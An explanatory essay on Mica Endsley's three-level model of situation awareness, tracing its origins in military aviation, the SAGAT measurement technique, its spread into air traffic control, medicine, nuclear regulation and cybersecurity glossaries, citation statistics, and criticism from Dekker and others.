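# Mica Endsley's Model of Situation Awareness: Its Influence from Aviation to AI

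## The three-level model and the people who carried it

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's perception of the elements around them, comprehension of what those elements mean, and projection of what they will do next. The term comes from military flying. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who later served as Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, developed the most widely used account of SA in the late 1980s at Northrop, a maker of combat aircraft. She divided SA into these three levels and devised a way to test how much of each a person has at a given moment. Researchers have since applied the model to air traffic control, driving, medicine, power grids, computer security and the supervision of AI systems.

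The model's influence is easy to overstate, because many people who say "situational awareness" mean little more than paying attention. Far fewer use Endsley's levels to design a display or a training course. Whether the levels are a good theory of what goes on in an operator's head is a separate question. Readers need some familiarity with the model to distinguish the popularity of the term from the practical use of the levels and their merit as a theory.

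### Two jets on one airway

Endsley published her definition of situation awareness (SA) in 1988 and restated it in 1995. It has three levels: "the perception of the elements in the environment within a volume of time and ...". The limits on time and space matter because an air traffic controller, for example, is responsible for only one sector of sky and a limited period. Endsley deliberately left "elements" general, so someone has to specify them for each job.

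Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, identified what each level of the model includes for controllers who handle aircraft in cruise. They interviewed eight instructors from the Federal Aviation Administration's academy for ninety minutes each, after replaying real incidents to jog their memories. They asked what the instructors were trying to achieve, what they had to decide to achieve it, and what they had to know to decide. The answers became a long list of information requirements, sorted by level.

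Suppose a controller has two jets flying towards each other on the same airway. One is eastbound, level at 27,000 feet. The other is westbound, passing 24,000 feet and climbing at 2,000 feet a minute to its assigned altitude of 28,000. They are 21 miles apart, and each covers seven miles a minute. American rules of the 1990s required aircraft at these heights to be at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or 5 miles apart horizontally (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997, *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*).

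Level 1 is taking in the data: each aircraft's identity, position, altitude, heading and speed; the climb; the clearance the westbound pilot accepted; and whether the pilot read it back correctly.

Level 2 is understanding what the data mean for the controller's goals. The two aircraft are now legally separated by a wide margin, 3,000 feet and 21 miles. But the westbound jet needs two more minutes to reach its target altitude, and it must pass through the other's altitude on the way. Endsley and Rodgers noted in 1994 that a novice can match an experienced controller at Level 1 and still fail to work out what the data mean together.

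At Level 3 the controller predicts what will happen next. The jets are closing at fourteen miles a minute, so they will meet in ninety seconds, just as the climbing jet reaches 27,000 feet. They will lose legal separation in about seventy seconds. The controller can stop the climb at 26,000 feet, with a minute left to do so, or turn one of the jets. Level 3 also includes foreseeing how either choice would affect fuel, workload and the rest of the traffic.

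The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is less clear than the numbering makes it seem. The 1994 list includes "projected time in airspace" under Level 2, though it is plainly a forecast.

A controller can also lose Level 3 awareness after reaching it. Endsley and Rodgers described a near-collision between a DC-10 and an L-1011. The controller had seen the potential conflict but became absorbed in secondary tasks, stopped watching it and did not mention it to the colleague who took over. One pilot swerved in time, but the manoeuvre injured 24 people.

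### What feeds awareness, and what it feeds

Endsley explained how the levels work in "Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems", published in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995. The theory begins with attention, which is limited. Sometimes goals direct it, as when a controller who wants to keep two jets apart looks for their altitudes. At other times something in the environment draws it, such as a flashing conflict alert, which may then change the goal. In Endsley's account, operators have to alternate between the two, because they would miss unexpected events if they only pursued goals and would never build a picture of the situation if they only reacted.

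Beginners hold what they notice in working memory, the small store in which people hold and combine new information. Calculations like those in the example above (21 miles at fourteen a minute, 3,000 feet at 2,000 a minute) fill it, and a busy sector requires many of them. Experienced controllers rely mostly on a mental model, a stored understanding of how a system works, which here covers how traffic flows through the sector and how each type of aircraft climbs. They also have a stock of typical situations. A controller who recognises "climber through opposite-direction traffic" grasps the meaning, the likely outcome and often the usual remedy in one step, with little load on working memory.

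Mental models also provide default values. A controller who has not checked a jet's climb rate will assume the normal one for its type. This is efficient and usually right, but it is also how experts go wrong. The 1997 report by Endsley and Rodgers reproduces Endsley's catalogue of SA errors. Most of the entries at Levels 2 and 3 are failures of this kind: a poor mental model, the wrong model, too much trust in defaults, or projecting a present trend too far ahead. For example, the ninety-second forecast for the westbound jet will be wrong if its climb slows as the air thins.

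The 1995 theory also includes factors outside the operator's head: the display, the complexity of the system, workload, stress and automation. Engineers can change these, which partly explains the model's appeal to them.

Endsley treats SA as a state of knowledge that comes before the decision, which comes before the action. Endsley and Rodgers explained why these are separate: even the best-trained controller will decide badly on a false picture of the situation, and a beginner may see exactly what is happening and not know what to do about it. A controller may also miss a conflict with no bad result because a pilot happens to level off early. Neither good nor bad results are therefore a reliable guide to awareness. I think the separation also makes the model testable. If SA were simply whatever successful operators have, "lost SA" would be another name for "made a mistake". Because Endsley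 separated SA from decisions and actions, she needed a way to measure it on its own.

### SAGAT

That measure is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Endsley described how to run it in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's conference proceedings, *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995).

The method starts with an analysis of what the job requires at each level, like the one for controllers. The experimenter turns those requirements into a bank of questions. Participants then practise, usually through three to five halts in the simulation, until the procedure no longer distracts them. During the trial, they do their job as normal. The experimenter freezes the simulation and blanks every display at a random moment, but never in the first three to five minutes or within a minute of another halt. Participants have up to about two minutes to answer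 as many questions as they can, without conferring. They should guess when unsure, because real decisions also rest on guesses. The simulation then resumes, and the experimenter scores the answers against the state of the simulation when it froze.

For the two jets, a Level 1 question would be "What is the westbound aircraft's altitude?", and the answer is that it is passing 24,000 feet. A Level 2 question would be "How far is the pair from the legal minimum?", and the answer is 2,000 feet vertically and 16 miles horizontally. A Level 3 question would be "Which pairs of aircraft will lose separation if they stay on their assigned courses?", and the answer is this pair. The altitude and separation questions come almost directly from the 1997 study by Endsley and Rodgers, who gave controllers a map of the sector showing the airways but not the aircraft and asked them to put the aircraft back.

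The randomness keeps participants from focusing on what they think will be tested. If they know that the experimenter cares about altitude, they watch altitude at the expense of other things, and an apparent gain in awareness is only a shift in attention. For the same reason, Endsley advised drawing questions from the whole bank even when testing a single display. The method needs between 30 and 60 answers per question for each design under comparison, and a task that can be frozen, which rules out live traffic. Halts could change the behaviour under study, but in a trial with six former fighter pilots Endsley found no significant effect on their kills or losses.

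### Before the model

Pilots used the phrase "situation awareness" (SA) long before researchers did. American fighter crews reportedly adopted it after Korea and Vietnam for the ability to know where everyone was in a dogfight and where they would be a moment later. By the early 1990s the Air Force's Chief of Staff, General McPeak, had raised concerns about SA, and the service's Armstrong Laboratory formed a team to bring together its scattered research on the subject. For that team, Vidulich, Dominguez and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers in *Situation Awareness* (1994). In one chapter Cynthia Dominguez, an Air Force captain, listed fifteen definitions published since 1985 and remarked, citing the psychologist Christopher Wickens, that nobody would accept anybody else's.

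Endsley's definition is one of the fifteen, and it looks less original beside the others than it does alone. A 1986 definition already included envisioning where friendly and enemy forces would be in the near term, and several others included some mixture of perceiving and integrating. Endsley put these elements in order. Eight of the fifteen definitions mention a pilot, an aircraft or flight, but hers mentions none of them. A nurse or a grid operator can therefore use it without changing a word, which probably mattered a good deal later on.

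Researchers also disagreed about whether SA is a process or a product. In their 1990 paper *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, Adams and Pew treated staying aware as a constructive process that competes with flying for mental resources. Two years later, they and several colleagues distinguished the process of becoming aware from its product. Endsley defined SA as the product and called the process "situation assessment". Dominguez leaned toward the process and preferred the term "extraction" to "perception", reasoning that pilots actively seek information rather than passively absorb it.

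The field held two large meetings in 1995, the year Endsley's theory paper appeared. *Situational Awareness* (1996), published by AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group, records 140 delegates at the Brussels meeting in April. About 200 people from twelve countries attended the Daytona Beach meeting in November.

### Northrop, Texas Tech, Marietta

Endsley worked in industry before she taught. According to *Mica R. Endsley*, Purdue University's profile of its former master's student, she was at Northrop from 1985 to 1990, rising from engineer to engineering specialist. She wrote about SAGAT there in 1987 and finished a doctorate at the University of Southern California in 1990, with a dissertation on the theory and measurement of SA. She therefore developed the theory and the test together, among people designing fighter cockpits. She taught industrial engineering at Texas Tech University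 from 1990 to 1997, and her last year there overlapped with a visiting post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Endsley then moved into consulting. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), written for the Air Force, extended the model from one operator to many dispersed teams and fitted it into the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop that American officers already knew. (This Jones is William M. Jones, not the Debra Jones of the handbook.) From 1997 Endsley ran SA Technologies, a design and research firm in Marietta, Georgia. She left in 2013 to become the Air Force's Chief Scientist, the first woman and the first person with a human-factors background to hold the post, and returned to the company in 2015.

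The first people to carry the model forward came from Texas Tech. In the Daytona Beach proceedings, Garland and Endsley thanked Esin Kiris, Debra Jones and David Kaber, all from the university, for being on site almost day and night. Kaber was a doctoral student whose 1996 dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, examined ways of sharing a task between a person and a computer, and whether they keep the operator engaged. He and Endsley published a taxonomy of levels of automation in 1999, and he later applied SA to studies of driving with adaptive cruise control. The work reached a second academic generation at North Carolina State University, where Kaber chaired the committee for Clamann's 2003 thesis, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, on who should decide when automation switches on.

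Jones also earned her doctorate in industrial engineering at Texas Tech. She and Endsley sorted pilots' and controllers' incident reports by the level at which awareness had failed. She then joined SA Technologies, where she became vice president of operations. Kiris co-wrote the 1995 experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people monitoring automation are slow to notice that it has failed and to take over. The proceedings list her at Texas Tech but don't give a degree or position, so it is unclear whether she was a student.

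For most of the others, the best evidence is the publication list of SA Technologies. Cheryl Bolstad, Laura Strater, Haydee Cuevas, Jennifer Riley and Erik Connors appear throughout its entries for the years around 2010, often on papers without Endsley's name. A company has little reason to list such papers unless its employees wrote them, so all five very probably worked there, though the list gives no job titles. Bolstad's link to Endsley is the oldest, since the two had published on display design in 1990, before Texas Tech and well before the company.

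They chose research topics to suit their customers, many of whom were military. Bolstad and Cuevas worked on teams, including ways to estimate a team's SA from what its members say to one another. Strater studied ad hoc command-and-control groups and training for soldiers. Riley applied the model to people who control robots. Connors applied it to electricity transmission in 2007, joined a project on the awareness of infantry platoon leaders in 2011, and wrote with Endsley on cyber defence in 2014. Christian Schulz, by contrast, was an outside collaborator, an anaesthetist in Munich. He was first author of a 2013 article in *Anesthesiology*, with Endsley among four co-authors.

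Nearly everyone in this account studied at Endsley's university, worked for her company or wrote with her. Their papers are good evidence of how the model spread, but weak evidence that people without those ties found it useful. Some outsiders did find it useful early on. The Daytona Beach programme included a question-based SA measure for nuclear control rooms by Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø, and a paper on anaesthesiology by Stephen Small, which came eighteen years before Schulz's.

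Endsley and Jones (2025) set out the working method in the handbook *Designing for Situation Awareness*, now in its third edition. The method follows the same steps as the controller study, on a larger scale. Designers find out what operators need to know at each level, design the display around that, then test whether operators know it. An early chapter lists the "SA demons" that undermine awareness. Later chapters apply the method to driving, healthcare, command and control, remotely operated vehicles and augmented reality, and the chapter on automation now has AI in its title.

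## Citation counts, standards and training rules

### Endsley's citation record

Citation counts cover researchers well beyond Endsley's own students, employees and co-authors. The website Rankless compares researchers using data from OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work. In June 2026, its page *Mica R. Endsley* (2026) listed 168 papers and about 32,100 citations. About 19,700 of these were "indexed", meaning that they came from papers in the index that had themselves been cited. Most of the other 12,400 therefore probably came from papers that nobody had cited yet.

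In December 2025 the same Rankless page showed only 128 papers and 12,500 indexed citations. The gain of 7,200 citations in six months probably came from a change in the database, since Endsley's work had taken more than thirty years to collect the first 12,500. OpenAlex (2025) launched a rebuilt index that November, with 190 million more works and better lists of references. In *Walden* (2026), Nick Haupka compared journal articles in both versions and found more references in the new one. Rankless was probably still using the old data in December. Average citations per paper also rose, from 98 to 117, so the forty extra papers under Endsley's name cannot explain the whole increase.

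Databases disagree for much the same reason. According to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, OpenAlex is considerably broader than Scopus or Web of Science, the two subscription indexes that universities have long relied on. It now includes datasets, software and the contents of thousands of repositories. A technical report that cites Endsley may therefore be missing from some indexes, so any figure for her citations needs to be given with its database and date.

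The 1995 theory article is first on Rankless's list of her most-cited papers. The scale of the accompanying graph runs to 5,000, so the article probably has around 5,000 indexed citations, about a quarter of her total. That would be an unusually large share for a researcher with so many citations, and a comparison with her peers also suggests this. The h-index in this table is the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

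| Researcher | Papers | Indexed citations | Citations per paper | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eduardo Salas | 516 | 41,100 | 80 | 103 |
| Christopher Wickens | 501 | 26,300 | 52 | 75 |
| Neville Stanton | 606 | 19,800 | 33 | 71 |
| Mica Endsley | 168 | 19,700 | 117 | 47 |
| Peter Hancock | 517 | 17,300 | 33 | 68 |
| John Lee | 317 | 15,600 | 49 | 56 |
| Paul Salmon | 466 | 13,500 | 29 | 62 |

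Endsley has almost as many citations as Stanton from just over a quarter as many papers, but she has the lowest h-index in the table. Her citations are concentrated in a few works. This is what one would expect if many authors cite her only for a definition in their opening paragraph, though the totals don't show how many do.

The totals also include citations by critics. Stanton and Salmon, for example, are leading proponents of distributed situation awareness, a rival account that places awareness in the whole system of people and tools instead of in one person's head. Their citations of Endsley count toward her total even when they are arguing against her.

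Reading the citing papers is more informative than counting them, and Christopher Wickens did this in *Situation Awareness: Review of Mica Endsley's 1995 Articles on Situation Awareness Theory and Measurement* (2008). He found that researchers had applied SA to training, error analysis, design, personnel selection, teamwork and automation. He called it a viable and important construct, though some disagreement remained about how to measure it. He also credited Endsley's articles with consolidating a decade of research, which is consistent with the many definitions of SA that already existed when she wrote them.

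### From the cockpit to the clinic

The fullest count of situation awareness (SA) research across fields is in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* by Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025). They searched four databases for English-language, peer-reviewed journal articles published between 1975 and April 2024, and found 4,129 records, or 3,598 without duplicates. At least two reviewers read each title and abstract, which left 3,014. The team then dropped 173 that did not apply SA to a particular field. That should leave 2,841 studies, but they report 2,860.

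Fang and colleagues assigned each study to a field according to its keywords and whose awareness it examined, such as a pilot's, a nurse's or a driver's. They started with a list based partly on one that Endsley published in 2015, then added some fields and merged overlapping ones, ending up with eleven. Driving had the most studies (600), followed by healthcare and medicine (572) and aviation (428). Together these three fields account for 56 per cent of the studies. Healthcare's high rank surprised the researchers because it has little connection with the origins of situation awareness research in aviation.

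The military, where the term began, has fewer studies than any of the three. But the search may have missed a good deal of military work, because it covered only journal articles and much of the early military research described above appeared in laboratory reports and conference proceedings.

Before 2000 there were few empirical studies, most of them in aviation. For the later decades, Fang and colleagues combine the fields into three groups. The "ergonomics-centred" group covers fields where people work through a machine, such as aviation, driving, power systems and traffic control. It grew from 111 studies in 2001–2010 to 735 in 2011–2020. The "human-centred" group, which includes healthcare, the military, emergency management, training and sport, grew from 58 to 680. Healthcare produced more studies than any other field in the 2010s.

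The third group, "machine-centred", covers autonomous systems and computer networks. It had 32 studies in the first decade, but the paper gives both 298 and 380 for the second. The paper's percentage shares match 298, while its growth rate matches 380. With 380 studies, this group grew by 1,088 per cent, just ahead of the human-centred group's 1,072. With 298, it grew by about 830 per cent and came second. Both figures show that research on autonomous systems has risen quickly since 2016.

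These counts cover all studies about SA, and many of those studies have little to do with Endsley's model. Research on team sports, for example, often uses distributed SA. Studies in the machine-centred group often attribute the awareness to a robot, a swarm of drones or a sensor network. Fang and colleagues describe network-security systems with one component to detect the situation, another to evaluate it and a third to predict how it will change. This sequence closely resembles Endsley's three levels, but she was describing what a person knows, and these systems may have no operator to question.

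### One definition, several glossaries

Official documents reach people who never read the journals, and their wording sometimes shows where a definition came from. Many people could independently define awareness as noticing things, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. But "within a volume of time and space" is such an unusual phrase that anyone who uses it almost certainly took it from Endsley, directly or through someone else.

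That phrase opens the definition in the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which covers US government systems that handle classified or military information. The April 2015 edition defines situational awareness as the perception of "an enterprise's security posture and its threat environment", the comprehension of the two together as risk, and "the projection of their status into the near future" (CNSS, 2015). The committee replaced Endsley's "elements" with an enterprise and its threats and kept nearly everything else.

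The entry gives no source, which is surprising because the committee wanted authoritative sources for its definitions and had expanded its reference list from 29 to more than 150. According to the foreword, the committee treats a definition without a source as "organic", meaning in effect its own, and most such definitions come from the 2010 edition. Endsley's wording may therefore have been in the glossary for years before anyone looked for its origin.

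Other agencies then drew on the CNSS glossary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes much of the US government's technical guidance on security, combines CNSS definitions with those from its own publications. Its *Glossary*, updated in March 2026, warns readers not to treat the entries as "official" or "preferred". An earlier NIST collection, Kissel's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* (2013), also pointed readers to CNSS definitions, and NIST has since withdrawn it.

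The National Initiative for Cybersecurity Careers and Studies (2015), a federal training programme, names the CNSS glossary as one of three sources for its definition. That definition includes comprehending the present state of a network and "projecting future states", but leaves out the volume of time and space. These glossaries look much more like one borrowed definition passed between agencies, the first of which did not name Endsley, than like independent endorsements of the three levels.

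The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *CRR Supplemental Resource Guide, Volume 10, Situational Awareness* (2016) quotes Endsley's 1995 definition in full, with her name and the year. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wrote the guide for the US Department of Homeland Security. It is for organisations that want to keep critical computer services running under attack.

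The guide quotes the definition but makes fairly little use of it. It describes a four-phase process in which an organisation plans for situational awareness, collects and analyses data, communicates the results and improves its methods. The aim is a "common operating picture" that every part of the organisation shares. Some of the advice fits Endsley's model well, such as showing operators only what is important to avoid overloading them. But the guide supports a government assessment called the Cyber Resilience Review, whose questions on situational awareness all concern monitoring and communicating information about threats. An organisation could presumably do well on them without finding out whether any of its staff understood the information or could predict what an attacker would do next.

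### Nuclear control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not credit Endsley, but its definition of situation awareness is close to her way of measuring it. One of the two documents its staff use to review control room designs is the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), known as NUREG-0711, which explains how to review an applicant's whole design programme. It was still the latest revision NRC listed in 2025.

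NUREG-0711 defines situation awareness as the degree to which the staff's "perception of plant parameters and understanding of the plant's condition" match the plant's real condition. The definition adds that this match "influences predictions about future states". All three of Endsley's levels are present, although prediction is an effect of awareness and not clearly part of it. The document's reference list includes nothing by Endsley.

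Endsley's SAGAT test also compares an operator's understanding with reality. An operator who is confident and attentive but wrong about the reactor's water level has poor situation awareness under either approach.

The other document is NUREG-0700, which contains detailed guidelines for displays, alarms and controls. The current edition, NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), has a shorter definition that covers only the relationship between the operator's understanding of the plant's condition and the actual condition. It no longer mentions perception separately or includes prediction. This newer definition is further from Endsley's than the commission's older one, so citing "the NRC definition" as support for the three levels is ambiguous without specifying which.

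Neither document creates legal requirements, and reviewers may accept a display that departs from a guideline. But SA has a practical consequence here that it lacks in the glossaries, because an applicant has to find some way to measure it. Before a new control room goes into service, operating crews work through scenarios on a simulator to show that people, procedures and equipment function together. NUREG-0711 includes the crew's situation awareness among the things to assess in these trials, along with workload and task performance.

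The two documents also contain a model of the operator's work, not Endsley's, that divides the main job into monitoring, detection, situation assessment, response planning and response implementation. "Situation assessment", Endsley's term for becoming aware, is only one step here in a sequence that ends in action.

### Pilots, anaesthetists and surgeons

Aviation instructors now judge pilots partly on the three levels. The competency framework of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also adopted, includes "situation awareness and management of information". A competent pilot perceives, comprehends and manages information, and anticipates its effect on the operation. This description follows Endsley's levels in order and adds the management of information, though her name does not appear. Instructors assess the competency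 by observing what pilots do, such as whether they check the state of the aircraft and its systems.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) follows Endsley's sequence less closely. Its *Pilot's Handbook of Aeronautical Knowledge* defines situational awareness as accurate perception and understanding of the factors that affect the safety of a flight, grouped under the flight, the pilot, the aircraft, the environment and the type of operation. This definition covers the first two levels of Endsley's model, but the third, the future effect of those factors, comes up only in the discussion that follows.

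Medicine took up SA largely through systems for rating clinicians' non-technical skills, meaning their cognitive and social skills. Fang and colleagues trace part of the growth in medical research on SA to work in 2003 by Fletcher, who included SA among the non-technical skills of anaesthetists. The resulting system, Anaesthetists' Non-Technical Skills (ANTS), divides SA into gathering information, recognising and understanding, and anticipating. The surgeons' system, Non-Technical Skills for Surgeons (NOTSS), divides it into gathering information, understanding information, and projecting and anticipating the future state. Endsley's influence is easier to see in NOTSS because it uses the word "projecting", which is fairly unusual in surgery.

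Both systems use Endsley's levels, but they measure behaviour rather than knowledge. A trained observer watches the clinician at work and rates each element on a four-point scale. An anaesthetist who looks at the monitor and warns the surgeon that blood pressure is about to fall will score well, but one who notices the same thing and keeps quiet may score badly. SAGAT avoids this problem by asking people what they know, but it requires stopping the task for up to two minutes while they answer. That isn't possible during a real operation, which observers can still rate.

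### Where only the term is shared

Some organisations use the term situation awareness without adopting Endsley's model. CPMI-IOSCO, a pairing of committees of central banks and securities regulators, published a definition for the financial system, which is reproduced in the Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management. It describes an ability to "identify, process and comprehend the critical elements of information" through intelligence about cyber threats, so that an institution can limit the damage from a harmful event. The definition includes comprehension but doesn't require projecting how the situation will develop.

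The US Coast Guard, one of the American armed services, has long taught its crews almost the same formula as the quoted words, applied to what is happening to the team and its mission. The bankers' definition therefore seems to belong to a second line of borrowing that owes little to Endsley. The Coast Guard version also lacks an explicit forecast.

The Arizona Emergency Information Network's definition is even further from Endsley's. It describes "all hazards situational awareness" as an ongoing process of gathering information by observation and by communicating with others, then integrating it to form a perception of the situation. This reverses Endsley's order by making awareness the process and perception its result. Nothing in the entry suggests that it was based on her work.

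### Influence without a citation

Wording as distinctive as the CNSS glossary's can show a debt to Endsley even without an acknowledgment. The pilot competency is a looser match, but it probably also draws on her work, since it lists perception, comprehension and anticipation together, in her order and under her term. The case is weaker for the NRC's definitions, because nuclear engineers could easily have arrived on their own at the idea of comparing an operator's beliefs with the state of the plant.

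None of this shows how people use the definition afterwards. The Homeland Security guide has the most complete citation, but its assessment covers only part of the concept. The NRC's reference list doesn't cite Endsley, yet its reviewers expect evidence about what operators know. A search for only her name would find the guide and miss the NRC. It would also miss an engineer who learned the three levels on a company course, worked out what operators needed to know at each one and redesigned an alarm screen to suit. Such work rarely produces a journal article, so citation counts can understate the model's practical use. They can also overstate its role in papers that borrow only a definition.

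## Incident studies, experiments and the critics

### Sorting errors by level

Endsley's error taxonomy applies her three levels to past incidents. An investigator identifies the action that caused the problem and works back to the error behind it. The operator may have lacked some piece of information (Level 1), had it but misunderstood it (Level 2), or understood the situation but misjudged what would happen next (Level 3). *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) classified anonymous reports from German hospitals in this way. The examples below come from that study. The adrenaline incident appears twice because it was unclear from the report which error had occurred.

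| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data not available | A handover may have left out the adrenaline still sitting in an infusion line |
| 1 | Data hard to detect | Noise in intensive care drowned out the emergency doctor's pager |
| 1 | Failure to monitor | Staff moved a patient without a monitor and found a systolic blood pressure of 60 on arrival |
| 1 | Misperception | Someone took a bag of starch solution for saline |
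| 1 | Memory loss | The anaesthetist may have heard about the adrenaline and forgotten it |
| 2 | Missing or incomplete mental model | An anaesthetist left a suction catheter in the airway, and the surgeon stapled it in place |
| 2 | Wrong mental model | Staff who did not know a type of pump gave a large dose by accident |
| 2 | Too much reliance on defaults | A nurse prepared ketamine at the usual 50 mg/ml instead of 1 mg/ml |
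| 3 | Missing or incomplete mental model | An anaesthetist saw an old tracheostomy scar but did not prepare for a difficult intubation |
| 3 | Projecting a trend too far | A patient collapsed just after the surgeon put in bone cement, in a hip replacement that had gone well until then |

Another of the German reports shows how hard it can be to choose a level. During an operation, a syringe of remifentanil, a strong painkiller, needed replacing. A nurse filled a new syringe with 50 ml of clear fluid and told the anaesthetist it was ready, with the label and the drug ampoule lying beside it. The anaesthetist connected the syringe, which held only saline. Over the next few minutes the patient's heart rate and blood pressure rose, and deepening the anaesthesia did not help. When the nurse came back, she asked whether the anaesthetist had added the remifentanil.

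Schulz and colleagues classed this as a Level 2 error, over-reliance on defaults, because a syringe that a nurse calls ready normally contains the drug. But the ampoule was in plain view, so another coder could reasonably class it as a Level 1 error, failure to observe. The nurse's message was also unclear, which would make it a Level 1 error too, missing data.

### What the counts show

Schulz and colleagues took the reports in strict order, from April to November 2013, to avoid picking ones that suited them. They read 248 and kept the 200 that concerned an individual hospital patient and involved anaesthesia or critical care. Two authors separately coded every case. Where one error had led to another, they recorded only the more basic one. For example, if a team didn't connect an oxygen monitor and so failed to understand that the patient's oxygen was falling, the case counted as one error,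 at Level 1.

They found an SA error in 163 of the 200 cases, or 81.5 per cent. Perception errors occurred in 38 per cent of all cases, comprehension errors in 31.5 per cent and projection errors in 12 per cent. The two coders initially agreed in 90 per cent of cases on whether there was an SA error, but in only 67 per cent on its level. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69 for the presence of an error and 0.48 for its level, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion with a third author.

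Debra Jones and Endsley had published a similar analysis for aviation in 1996. They used 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports from American pilots and controllers. They placed 76.3 per cent of the errors at Level 1, 20.3 per cent at Level 2 and 3.4 per cent at Level 3. These shares add up to 100, so they evidently leave out incidents without an SA error. Calculated the same way, the hospital shares are 46.6, 38.7 and 14.7 per cent.

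Schulz and colleagues suggest that anaesthetists make more errors at the higher levels because hospital staffing and training are less standardised than in commercial aviation. They also point out that a pilot always has an altimeter, whereas an anaesthetist has to decide which measurements to take. Either explanation could be true. The rule about recording the more basic error can't explain the difference, since it pushes hospital cases towards Level 1. The weak agreement on levels is a bigger worry, because a different pair of coders might have produced a noticeably different split.

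Neither set of reports can show how often awareness fails in ordinary work. Staff choose what to report, and they are less likely to report severe complications that might end in court. The reports also lack a comparison with uneventful operations. Anaesthetists may trust a nurse's word about a syringe thousands of times without harm, in which case the same "error" is also normal practice.

Pilots and controllers rarely describe their own incidents in terms of situation awareness. *Coincidence Between the Scientific and Folk Uses of the Term “Situation(al) Awareness”* (2011) covers 81,378 ASRS reports, of which only 1,151 (1.4 per cent) mention it. But Schulz and colleagues cite earlier aviation research that found SA problems in 59 to 88 per cent of operational errors. A pilot who writes "I didn't see the other aircraft" has described a Level 1 error without using the term, so the gap doesn't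 prove the researchers wrong, though it does mean the high percentages depend on how analysts read the reports.

In a 2020 study, Irwin and Kelly of Saint Louis University built a model of pilots' awareness from 223 ASRS narratives without using the taxonomy. The model consists of attention, perception, interpretation, decision-making and action. Its early steps resemble Endsley's, but it has no separate projection stage, and it includes decisions and actions, which Endsley keeps out of SA.

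### Does "lost SA" explain anything?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that much of this vocabulary explains very little. Their main example was "complacency", the supposed tendency of people to trust automation too much. They argued that such terms replace one label with another without breaking the problem down into anything more measurable, that no evidence could show the terms to be wrong, and that people soon stretch them to situations they don't fit. Dekker later argued against SA itself. If an investigator says that an anaesthetist connected the wrong syringe because of lost SA, and the only sign of lost SA is the wrong syringe, the explanation is circular.

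People who find the concept useful have noticed this too. The keynote in a 2016 issue of HindSight, a safety magazine for air traffic controllers and pilots, compared citing "a loss of situational awareness" to saying that someone died of a heart attack, which gives the reader some information but not what caused it.

Endsley's taxonomy is better than the bare phrase on this point, because a hospital can act on a finding such as "noise drowned out the pager". The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. In the bone-cement case, the main sign that the anaesthetist failed to project what would happen is that the collapse came as a surprise, and it might have surprised anyone. The 37 hospital cases without an SA error do not help much either, because the coders either found no critical action or could not trace it to an SA error. They had no separate category for staff who understood exactly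 what was happening and still made a mistake.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker and his co-authors in 2008. They cited many experiments on SA, mental workload and trust in automation, and argued that researchers can measure SA and distinguish it from attention, memory and decision-making. An operator's SA can be accurate or inaccurate because there is a "ground truth" to compare it with.

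This reply works well for SAGAT, Endsley's freeze-and-question test. Participants answer before anyone knows how the trial will end, so a low score can't be inferred from a bad result. The reply works much less well for incident reports, where the coder already knows the outcome. Some studies, such as Endsley and Rodgers's 1997 report, fall in between. Twenty controllers watched re-creations of 14 real operational errors and reported what they were aware of. This gives direct evidence of awareness in real traffic, though from people who were not controlling it.

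*En Route Operational Errors and Situation Awareness* (Durso, Truitt and colleagues, 1998) found another way to separate awareness from error. Among American controllers who had made errors in 1993, it compared those who knew that an error was developing with those who didn't. The two groups did not differ in personnel or traffic situation. Since every controller in the comparison had made an error, "unaware" had to mean something other than "made an error".

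Endsley replied to her critics in *Situation awareness misconceptions and misunderstandings* (2015). She said her model is not static, because it includes a feedback loop in which people gather information, act and change the situation they are in. She also denied that it puts everything inside the head. Wickens (2015) agreed with her about the critics' fallacies and strongly endorsed SA for practical use, but he singled out the line between SA and decisions and the difficulty of Level 3 for discussion. In *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015), Flach objected to treating mind and world as two separate systems, but acknowledged that people now debated this in terms of SA because of Endsley's model.

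Dekker later objected on ethical grounds that investigators, coroners and prosecutors had adopted the phrase, so a practitioner could be accused of "losing" something that researchers had invented. He and Roel van Winsen cited an operator who went to prison after prosecutors successfully argued that he had neglected a duty to maintain SA. Schulz and colleagues recognise this danger, warning that it is easy to say afterwards what someone should have known and that their method usually can't establish whether the individual was responsible. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, still object to the wider habit of treating people as components of a work system.

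### Awareness in the system

Like Dekker, supporters of distributed situation awareness dislike blaming a single broken part, but they want to keep the concept of situation awareness (SA). *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply to Dekker, argues in its subtitle that systems, not people, lose SA.

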